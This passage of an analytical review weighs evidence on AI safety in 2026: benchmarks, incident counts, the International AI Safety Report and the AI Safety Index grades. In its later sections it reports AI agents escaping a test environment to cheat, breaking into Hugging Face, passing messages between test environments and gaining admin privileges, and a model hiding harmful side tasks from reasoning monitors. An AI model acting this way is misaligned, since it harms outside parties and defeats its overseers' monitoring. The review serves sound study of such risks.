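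A reviewer could present this change as a retreat from an ambitious goal or as a sign that the tools had become useful. Lindsey's reasons for it have more to do with the models than with the research. Developers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad plans, but newer models could do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Misbehaviour by AI systems, including attacks on real computers, had also created a need for investigators who could work out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

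In 2025, Leech listed the newer models' longer and more faithful written reasoning among the year's safety improvements. A year later, both Anthropic and OpenAI saw this advantage shrinking. Although published knowledge accumulates, a safeguard can lose its value when models change, so reviewers can't simply add one year's safety gains to the next.

### The AI Index on responsible AI

The AI Index has a chapter on "responsible AI", which covers safety along with privacy, fairness, transparency and other aims. Almost all leading developers publish results on the main capability benchmarks, but the chapter's table of safety and responsibility benchmark results for seven recent models is mostly empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of these benchmarks. The AI Index notes that companies run internal safety tests but rarely report them in a form that outsiders can compare. On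 a separate index of how much developers disclose about their models, the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, so outsiders had even less of the information that Leech's sum requires.

Safety scores, where they exist, have some of the same problems as capability scores. On HELM Safety, a collection of safety benchmarks, most models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. The tests may be close to saturation, which makes it hard for reviewers to tell whether safety is still improving.

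High scores in ordinary use also don't guarantee safety under attack. AILuminate, another benchmark, tests models with both normal prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's defences. Most models earned a "good" or "very good" rating in normal use, but nearly all scored lower under attack, some by a whole grade or more. The chapter's summary says scores dropped for "all models tested", but the main text says "nearly every". Since the attack results identify models only by number, readers can't use them to choose a safer model or follow one developer's progress.

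Improving one aspect of responsible AI can make another worse. Stanford HAI describes an experiment by Kemmerzell and Schreiner on programs that classify images of faces. Adding noise during training protected the privacy of the people in the data but reduced fairness and lowered accuracy by up to 33 percentage points. No method improved all four aims studied. These were small image classifiers, so the size of the effects may not carry over to today's language models, but the general problem does occur there. In their test on Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues had to reject any method that reduced one alignment failure while significantly worsening another.

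### Why incident counts are hard to interpret

The chapter's most quotable figure is for harm in the real world. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. It would be easy to conclude that AI became 55% more dangerous, but the count combines three things:

recorded incidents = amount of AI use × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

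If AI use doubled in 2025 and the database's editors recorded the same share of incidents as before, then incidents per use fell by about 22%. If use grew by only a quarter, incidents per use rose by about 24%. If journalists also reported a larger share of incidents, the true rate was lower than calculated in both cases. The count alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

The total depends heavily on how incidents are collected. Human editors review every submission to the AI Incident Database, which keeps the quality high but favours English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD runs an automated monitor that searches the news in many languages. It found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Stanford HAI notes that both sources show a sharp increase. This makes a real rise in incidents more likely, but both sources rely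 heavily on news coverage, so growing public interest in AI would also raise both counts.

In a survey of organisations, the share reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Better detection could explain some of that increase. The share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% over the same period, and companies with a policy are more likely to notice and record their failures.

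Counting incidents also ignores how serious they are. The chapter's examples include praise for Hitler from Grok (the chatbot on the social network X), a series of scams with fake videos of a Chinese actor, and websites imitating a bankrupt American fabric shop. A single entry may be one embarrassing answer or a fraud with many victims. In the last two cases, criminals used AI tools to deceive people, so better alignment in the sense that Leech and Barak discuss might have done little to prevent them.

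## What expert panels judge: the evidence on risk and the conduct of companies

Two reviews rely on panels of experts to judge how serious AI risks are and whether companies are managing them well, which incident counts and safety benchmarks don't show. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues assess the published evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it may cause and how well safeguards work. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers grade the conduct of AI companies.

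### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for the report. His writing team has 33 other members: two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl), three chapter leads and 28 more, mostly from universities and think tanks. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition, so the leading developers could comment on how it described the risks from their own products.

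The writers adopt the comments they think are appropriate, so governments have influence but no veto. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line.

According to the report's abstract, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of the advisory panel. The usual description, "over 30 countries and international organisations", refers to all 32. Nominees can be working researchers. According to the Australian government, its nominee was Liming Zhu, a research director at Data61, which is part of the national science agency.

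Official announcements describe the report as "backed" by these countries and organisations, but it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any government that supported it.

The United States is not among the 29 countries, although the 2025 edition named its Department of Commerce. Bengio has confirmed that US officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were withdrawing from international agreements. Their absence weakens the report's claim to be a shared international assessment, since many leading developers are American.

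### Evidence, disagreement and advice

Bengio and colleagues accept several kinds of evidence and try to make clear which kind supports each claim. They have robust data on some present harms, such as those from AI-generated media. For risks from future systems, they rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Each section of their report lists gaps in the evidence.

Much of the information about frontier models comes from the companies that make them. In a table of example systems, the references for 11 of the 12 language models have an asterisk, which appears to mark company sources. The exception is Apertus, a model from Swiss universities. An independent writing team can treat company information sceptically but usually has no substitute for it.

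The writers disagree on many points. They include Tom Davidson, who has argued that AI could rapidly accelerate its own development, and Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to transform society gradually, as earlier technologies did. The report handles these differences by describing a range of views. For example, it treats a slowdown in AI progress, continued growth at the current rate and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible. It also says that some economists expect new work to offset job losses, while others think automation could significantly reduce employment and wages.

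This wording is fair to both sides, but readers can't tell how many contributors hold each view or how confident they are. A statement that everyone can accept may also be too weak to guide a decision. The 2026 edition partly addresses this by adding forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress.

The report makes no policy recommendations because it is meant to inform governments' decisions. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful policies, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Balancing these dangers is partly a political choice. Omitting recommendations probably also makes it easier for governments with very different policies to take part.

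Still, a statement about what works can easily read like advice. Bengio and colleagues write that several layers of safeguards make AI systems more robust. IISD, a policy research organisation, summarised this as a recommendation and put "Recommends Solutions" in its headline.

### What the 2026 edition found

Bengio and colleagues found that capabilities continued to improve during 2025, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous work. Leading systems reached gold-medal level on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. More of the improvement came from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model use more computation to work through a problem before answering. But capabilities remained "jagged". Systems that answered expert-level science questions still had trouble counting objects in a picture or recovering from basic errors during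 a long task.

The report has sections on eight kinds of risk:

| Risk | Main finding | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content and crime | Criminals use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent | Little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are |
| Influence and manipulation | In experiments, AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing | Real cases exist but are not widespread |
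| Cyberattacks | In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software | Unclear whether attackers or defenders will benefit more |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI can provide expert-level laboratory instructions | Unclear how much material barriers still hold attackers back |
| Unreliability | Systems invent information, write faulty code and give misleading advice | Current techniques help, but not enough for many high-stakes uses |
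| Loss of control | Current systems lack the capabilities for it | They are improving in relevant areas, such as autonomous operation |
| Jobs | No effect on overall employment so far | Some signs of lower demand for early-career workers in fields such as writing |
| Human autonomy | Reliance on AI may weaken critical thinking | The evidence is early |

The findings on safeguards are also mixed. Getting harmful answers from models has become harder, but users sometimes still succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers can't recall after release. Because some safeguards will probably fail, Bengio and colleagues also discuss ways to limit the damage, such as strengthening critical infrastructure.

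In *Yoshua Bengio*, Transformer's interview about the report, its chair worried that companies could use AI to build monopolies and that politicians could use it against their opponents. He thought the media and the public paid too little attention to these problems. The report gives eight risks their own sections, but concentration of power is not one of them, which suggests that the chair's priorities alone don't determine the contents.

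### Updates between editions

Before the 2026 edition, the team published two shorter "key updates" to give policymakers a reliable summary of important changes between full reports. The first, announced on 15 October 2025, covered capabilities and risks (PR Newswire, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The second, on risk management and technical safeguards, followed on 25 November (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). Bengio, Clare and Prunkl acknowledged in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year was not enough.

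The 2026 edition states that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. But METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the report, could complete tasks that take a person 70 minutes about 80% of the time. If "reliably" means about 80% of the time, the report's figure was less than half of METR's within weeks of publication.

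The section on cyberattacks became dated almost as quickly. In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in nearly every major operating system and browser. The model wrote working attacks without human guidance, and some runs cost less than $50. Careful review can't prevent this kind of error, because the evidence didn't exist when the writers finished.

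### How the AI Safety Index works

At the start of December, the Future of Life Institute still listed the summer 2026 edition on its home page. The institute chose the nine companies mainly for how capable their models are, and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment** (six indicators) covers a company's tests of its current models and whether it lets outsiders test them.
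- **Current harms** (nine) includes safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks** (four) covers how the company's published plans identify, measure, reduce and govern risks.
- **Existential safety** (four) covers strategy and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability** (four) covers legal structure and the protection of whistleblowers.
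- **Information sharing** (ten) includes published technical details, voluntary commitments and the company's position on regulation.

Most of the evidence is public. To fill some of the gaps, the institute sent each company 35 questions on subjects such as whistleblowing, external testing, financial ties between companies and their outside testers, and the use of new models inside the company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered for other recent editions.

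The reviewers received the evidence on 3 June 2026. They are unpaid, and most are professors of machine learning or specialists in AI governance. Each graded companies only in the domains that matched their expertise, using fixed standards rather than comparing the companies with one another. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit.

The institute converts letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for A+ to 0 for F, and takes two averages:

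domain score = average of the reviewers' grades for that domain

overall score = sum of the six domain scores ÷ 6

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
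| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

Existential safety is the weakest domain, as the table shows. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at any of the three leading companies, which scored higher than the rest for their research and their support of outside researchers. Similar problems appeared in the previous edition, in which Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had some of the worst grades possible (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*).

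Some reviewers also questioned the companies' technical approach. One argued that interpretability can't be the main safety strategy because detecting a problem does not prevent it, and because looking inside a model leaves out how people use it. One comment extended this objection to alignment, which may work "too well" when a chatbot agrees with a suicidal user or helps a hacker. This dispute is partly about what "alignment" means, since many researchers, including those who tested automated alignment research on ten problems in 2026, would count such excessive agreement as a failure of alignment.

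### Working out Anthropic's grade

Anthropic's six letters correspond to these numbers:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66. The difference is probably due to rounding. The institute appears to average the exact domain scores but round each one down to a printed letter, so an exact score of 2.6 in risk assessment, for example, would still appear as C+. All nine companies have published overall scores higher than the averages of their printed letters, as expected if the letters are rounded down.

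Two widely reported findings, that no company did better than a C+ and that three companies failed, also depend on rounding down. A B- starts at 2.7 and a C+ at 2.3, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. OpenAI's grade appears as a C+ in one place in the Index's text but as a C in the table. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI would have a C+, and only Mistral would fail.

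Equal weighting is another choice. A company's plan for avoiding a catastrophe counts exactly as much as its information sharing. The following scores, calculated from the printed letters, show how much other choices would matter:

| Weighting | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six domains equal | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.95 |
| Existential safety counts for half | 2.05 | 1.78 | 1.57 |
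| Existential safety left out | 2.80 | 2.26 | 2.14 |
| Information sharing left out | 2.40 | 1.98 | 1.80 |

Anthropic's grade could range from a C to a B-, but the order of the top three companies stays the same, so their ranking is more reliable than their letter grades. Lower down, the 0.01 difference between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is not meaningful.

### How much depends on disclosure

Anthropic's lead depends on its openness. It is the only one of the nine companies that publishes both the standing instructions for its chatbot and a description of how its models should behave. If its information-sharing grade fell from B+ to Mistral's D-, its overall score would drop to about 2.2, slightly below OpenAI's.

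The true effect of not disclosing information would be larger, because reviewers need published evidence in the other domains too. A company with excellent but secret safety tests would do badly in risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that official company documents are truthful. It doesn't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this.

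Disclosure can also hurt a company. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its external testing related to its internal use of new models. It revealed that some testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, and the Index criticises it for this. The other companies may have done the same or worse, but there is no evidence to judge them by.

The comparison is especially difficult for Chinese companies. Chinese law requires some security assessments before release, but public voluntary commitments are less common there than in the United States, so the institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not published safety frameworks, and their grades may still partly reflect a system in which companies report more to the state than to the public.

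A good grade also does not guarantee a safe product, as eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, stresses that Anthropic came first even though reviewers criticised its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have dropped earlier bans on military use, but the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic.

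### What panels can do that a checklist can't

Human reviewers can notice when a company's conduct is worse than its written policies, and they can consider facts that a formula would include only if its designers had anticipated them. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well on paper, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops a former employee from criticising it. They also considered lawsuits over deaths and self-harm alongside OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's benchmark scores.

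Panels also help when evidence comes from many fields. Few people could competently assess virology, cybersecurity and labour economics, all of which Bengio and colleagues cover. Their process is slow, but its many rounds of comment give specialists a chance to catch mistakes. The Future of Life Institute has a smaller panel but publishes about 85 pages of evidence, so readers can check the facts behind a grade.

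Despite these advantages, a panel's summary can overstate how much its members agree. The Index's key findings state that panellists judged efforts by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to be "entirely inadequate". In the detailed section, the phrase comes from a single reviewer and applies only to Anthropic's plan, which the reviewer called "sensible but entirely inadequate".

The summary also says that "reviewers" think the companies' weakened promises to pause development have "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The detailed section attributes that judgement to one reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic. A reader who sees only the summary therefore can't tell how many of the seven reviewers shared the harshest opinions. The companies did weaken their promises. Anthropic, for example, replaced a promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider a pause, depending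 on what competitors do. Axios took the findings as a sign that voluntary safety commitments were eroding before governments had created a lasting alternative.

### Who chooses the panel

The choice of reviewers can affect a panel's verdict. The Index's panel includes David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on extinction risk from AI, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Both know the subject well, but a panel with more sceptics of extreme risks would probably have graded existential safety differently. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It acknowledges that their backgrounds inevitably affect their judgements, and it does not claim that the panel covers every relevant field.

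The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, has its own interests. In February 2026, it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators also involve the institute's own work. Companies earn credit on one for answering its questionnaire, and on the other for endorsing a statement against building superintelligence that it organised in 2025. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, these two could change an overall score by at most about 0.14 points, which is small but more than Anthropic or OpenAI needed for a higher letter grade.

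Bengio's report has a wider range of contributors and is not backed by a campaign, but the same people often work on several assessments. Stuart Russell is a senior adviser to the report and a reviewer for the Index, and Yi Zeng is also involved in both. SaferAI, a non-profit, supplied the indicators for the Index's safety frameworks domain, and one of its staff led a chapter of the report.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that governments may have no time left to act once they have clear evidence. The warning is close to the evidence dilemma in Bengio's own report. The argument may well be right, but the two reports don't confirm it independently, since Bengio helped lead both.

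Publishing individual grades would answer some of these objections to the Index. The institute keeps them confidential, perhaps so that reviewers can be frank about powerful companies. If five people graded a domain and one changed a grade from F to C, the domain score would rise by 0.4 and the overall score by almost 0.07. One reviewer's grade in one domain could therefore have been enough to give Anthropic a B-.

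## Which developments matter for long-run risk

A year of AI contains far more events than any review can cover, and expert panels can judge only the events selected for them. Reviewers who care about long-run risk, meaning very large or irreversible harm from AI systems more capable than today's, therefore need a criterion for choosing events. Most state a scope instead. Bengio and colleagues cover "emerging risks" at the frontier of capability, and the Shallow Review team covers technical work to prevent large unintended harm from future systems. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Reviewers can use a scope to decide which subjects belong in a review, but not which of two events on the same subject matters more.

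Other reviewers only imply a criterion through their choices. Benaich writes that much of the work goes into "deciding what deserves your attention", and heads the safety section "agents have attacked real systems". That suggests a preference for real-world effects over test results, but the section also includes two laboratory findings. Euronews lists "13 moments that shaped AI safety", including both fake images and a mathematical proof, without explaining what shaping means. Five criteria account for most of what these reviewers select.

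### Crossing a danger threshold

A danger threshold is a level of capability that a developer defines in advance as needing stronger safeguards. Anthropic has thresholds for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could carry out serious sabotage in organisations that rely on them. OpenAI has a "critical" level for cyberattack skills.

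The argument for prioritizing thresholds starts from the premise that some abilities make possible a catastrophe that was previously out of reach. Experts can describe those abilities before any model has them, and a developer that has published the description will find it harder to explain away an awkward result. Crossing a threshold is therefore more informative about danger than an equally large gain on an ordinary benchmark.

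The abilities are hard to describe precisely enough. Anthropic admits that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The definitions also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. The company has replaced its promise to pause with what Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls "more flexible responses". A reviewer who reports a crossing should therefore name the policy version and explain what it required the company to do next.

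Anthropic defines its threshold for automated AI research fairly exactly, but the definition still leaves room for dispute. The company would reach the threshold if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also reach it if it were to "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate, as long as automation plausibly explained much of the doubling and the trend seemed likely to bring further acceleration. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied the effective computing power behind a model by nine (a factor of three from more computing and another three from better algorithms), a doubled year would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

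Informed readers who applied this definition in November 2026 reached different answers. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against this. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, judged on 6 November that the company had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Yet in a document dated 9 November, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that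 both statements can be true, because the first concerns the direction of the company's research and the second concerns a single model.

Counting expectations as evidence is one answer to the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after it has happened. But outsiders can check an observation more easily than an expectation. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

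A threshold also imposes a sharp cutoff on a gradual change. METR's best estimate of the speed-up, for example, was just short of double. A true value of 1.95 would be nearly as worrying as 2.05, but it would not meet the threshold.

### AI taking over AI research

Anthropic explains in its policy that faster AI research could bring on every other danger it lists, and quickly. Laid out in full, the argument has four premises:

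1. AI systems do a growing share of the work of building new AI systems.
2. This makes capability improve faster.
3. The improved systems do still more of the work, so the speed-up reinforces itself.
4. Safety research, regulation and public understanding don't speed up by as much.

If all four are true, people will have less time to find and correct each problem before the next generation of models arrives. Anthropic adds in *When AI builds itself* that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control, though it does not regard such systems as inevitable.

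The evidence for the first premise is good, at least for one company. Benaich reports that, on Anthropic's internal index, Claude led 26% of measured research and development work on models in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But a share of the work doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, they would finish 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. This calculation leaves out experiments that AI can run and nobody would otherwise have had time for. METR's attempt to measure the pace of improvement is therefore better evidence for the second premise than any count of tasks.

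The third premise is the most disputed, and a small calculation shows why it matters. Suppose the next level of capability takes 12 months to reach, and each new level halves the time needed for the one after. The steps take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, and their total never exceeds 24 months. If each level shortens the next step by only a tenth, the total stays below 120 months. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Shortages of chips or harder research problems could interrupt either series. Benaich is excited by the automation of research, but still writes that sustained and fully autonomous improvement "remains to be demonstrated".

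On the fourth premise, Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that AI can speed up safety research too. But their agents needed clear scores to work towards, and governments have no comparable way to pass laws faster.

### Acting against instructions or evading oversight

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyberattack skills escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were trying to cheat on the test. Benaich reports that METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, found that about 700 agents took part. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that they were exceeding their task, but continued.

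Incidents like this can matter more than their damage would suggest, because a small incident can be evidence about the chance of a large one. In most earlier demonstrations of misbehaviour, researchers had written the temptation into a fictional scene, so a model might have been playing along with a story. When models break rules without such a prompt, the behaviour is better evidence of the tendencies they learned in training. If developers train later models in similar ways, those tendencies may persist, and a more capable model could do greater harm and hide it better.

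This argument depends on the tendency persisting, and it may not. Anthropic's work on blackmail showed that developers can greatly reduce a particular kind of misbehaviour once they know about it. The circumstances at OpenAI were also unusual, since the agents had reduced safeguards and some of their tasks were accidentally impossible. It's even debatable whether the attack happened outside a contrived test, because the tasks were artificial but the company the agents broke into was real.

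Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the popular word “rogue” for such events, calling it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures other important issues. That is a fair criticism of the headlines, but a reviewer applying the criterion only needs to compare what the agents did with what people had authorised them to do, without deciding whether the agents were rebellious or merely persistent.

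### Losing the ability to measure models

Safeguards depend on somebody noticing a problem. If tests no longer separate safe models from unsafe ones, good results stop being reassuring, and a company can cross a danger threshold or release a model that behaves badly without knowing it. This is a reason to rank a failure of measurement as more serious than most bad test results, since a bad result at least shows that the test worked.

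OpenAI's agents are an example from before the attack. They had been leaving messages for one another across separate test environments since May, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79*, and OpenAI did not find out that some had gained administrative privileges until they caused a service outage on 4 July. The October version of Anthropic's prospectus warned more generally that the company might not identify a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. By 2 November, Zinner reports, the company had added that this had already happened.

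The problem could get worse as AI systems do more of the analysis behind risk assessments. Anthropic recommends in its policy that companies at that stage consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

Some losses of the ability to measure AI systems are easier to repair than others, so a reviewer should explain what people can no longer measure and why. A saturated benchmark needs harder questions. Evaluation awareness is more serious, because a harder test doesn't help if the model recognises it as a test. Sometimes it may be enough to change what monitors can see. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, GPT-6 Astra hid harmful side tasks from monitors that read only its reasoning, but Benaich reports that its success at hiding them fell to near zero when the monitors could also see its actions. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report prevented outsiders from checking measurements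 that insiders had already made, and the company or a law could change that without new research.

### Changing what informed people expect

People who read last year's review already have some view of the risk. An event they fully expected gives them little reason to revise it, so on this argument a reviewer should concentrate on events that ought to change their minds. The standard rule for revising a belief makes this precise:

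new odds = old odds × (chance of the event if the risk is high ÷ chance of the event if the risk is low)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk of losing control of AI is high, which is odds of 1 to 4. If she thought an attack like the one on Hugging Face had a 60% chance of happening in a high-risk world and a 20% chance in a low-risk one, the attack triples her odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%. If another reader also started at 20% but thought the attack had a 90% chance in a high-risk world and an 80% chance in a low-risk one, it raises his estimate only to about 22%.

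Reactions to the attack show that informed people did differ in this way. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, argued in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that it had been bound to happen. The newsletter *AI Radar #35* describes it as exactly the kind of failure that safety researchers had warned about for years. The attack mostly confirmed what people who had made that prediction already believed, so it should have mattered more to those who had dismissed the warnings.

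People can learn from an event that didn't surprise them. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported in July that Toner had also called on OpenAI to publish far more detail. When METR later published its 91-page investigation, Platformer noticed astonished messages on social media within hours. Much of the new information seems to have come from the investigation rather than the first news of the attack.

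It is hard to tell afterwards whether a development surprised people. Mowshowitz wrote that METR's report on Anthropic had moved many people towards shorter timelines, but this is one writer's impression of a community that is unusually worried about AI. Forecasts recorded in advance would be stronger evidence.

### Adoption and institutions

All five criteria give great weight to what models can do or how they behave. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers of the International AI Safety Report, think this is mostly the wrong thing to focus on. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares the spread of AI with that of electricity and the internet.

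According to a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the development and adoption of AI into invention, innovation and diffusion. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool widely. Diffusion is slow because people have to change their habits, rules and organisations. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers create it. This gives individuals, organisations and policymakers many chances to intervene. In contrast to threshold-based criteria, they write in the subtitle of another essay that "there is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts".

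Radiology fits their account. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016.

A reviewer who accepted this view would spend less space on model releases, including disappointing ones, and more on who uses AI, for what, and under which rules. Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people, because their argument doesn't depend on how good any one model is. For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, the ability of institutions to withstand and recover from harm.

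The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes several of these points, including that benchmarks don't always measure usefulness and that adoption is slow where safety matters. But it disputes the conclusion, arguing that AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, even if it spreads gradually.

The events of 2026 suggest that a model can do harm before it spreads through society. OpenAI's agents harmed an outside company during a test, before any customer had adopted the model. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that internal testing is a form of deployment and that the attack exposed weak controls, which are an institutional failure. But if running a model inside one company counts as deployment, a deployment can be dangerous without slow diffusion through society. Automated research doesn't depend on slow diffusion either. Claude's share of the measured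 work at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, far faster than a hospital changes how it works.

Their account is therefore more convincing for jobs, productivity and other effects that require many people to adopt a tool than for cyberattacks or loss of control, which can affect people who haven't adopted anything.

### Present harm

Another objection is that reviewers should prioritise harm that has already happened over harm that might happen later. Present victims certainly exist, and governments can help them now, but dramatic warnings about the future may use up limited attention. Such warnings can even help the companies they appear to criticise. The technology historian Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so also advertises the industry. Lawfare applies the idea to the attack on Hugging Face, which also showed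 how capable OpenAI's models were, but says it is not accusing OpenAI of staging the attack.

The main reply is that even a small increase in the chance of a very large disaster matters, because expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm if it happens. A development that adds a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster killing a billion people adds 1,000 expected deaths, even though it will probably kill nobody. Some disasters would also be impossible to correct afterwards. The weakness of this reply is that nobody can measure such a small change in probability, so a reviewer could justify almost any ranking by choosing a suitable number.

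Ranking present harm first is reasonable in a general review of AI, but it would change the subject of a review of long-run risk. Present harm can still be important evidence for such a review, because how quickly a company withdraws a harmful feature and how regulators respond indicate how well the same institutions might handle something worse. The suspicion of criti-hype is also a good reason to check who benefits from a claim. For example, Anthropic made its statement about accelerated research in a prospectus, where a company has legal reasons to disclose risks and commercial reasons to appear advanced.

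### Five developments of 2026

The criteria give very different results for the same events. In January, people used X's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that they made three million in a matter of days, according to Euronews. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July, and Anthropic made its statement about its threshold on 10 November. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

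The fifth development is a trend, the falling cost of inference (running a model after training). Benaich cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost after a year is about 8% (0.53⁴) of its starting level, a 13-fold fall.

The table shows one reasonable way to rate each development.

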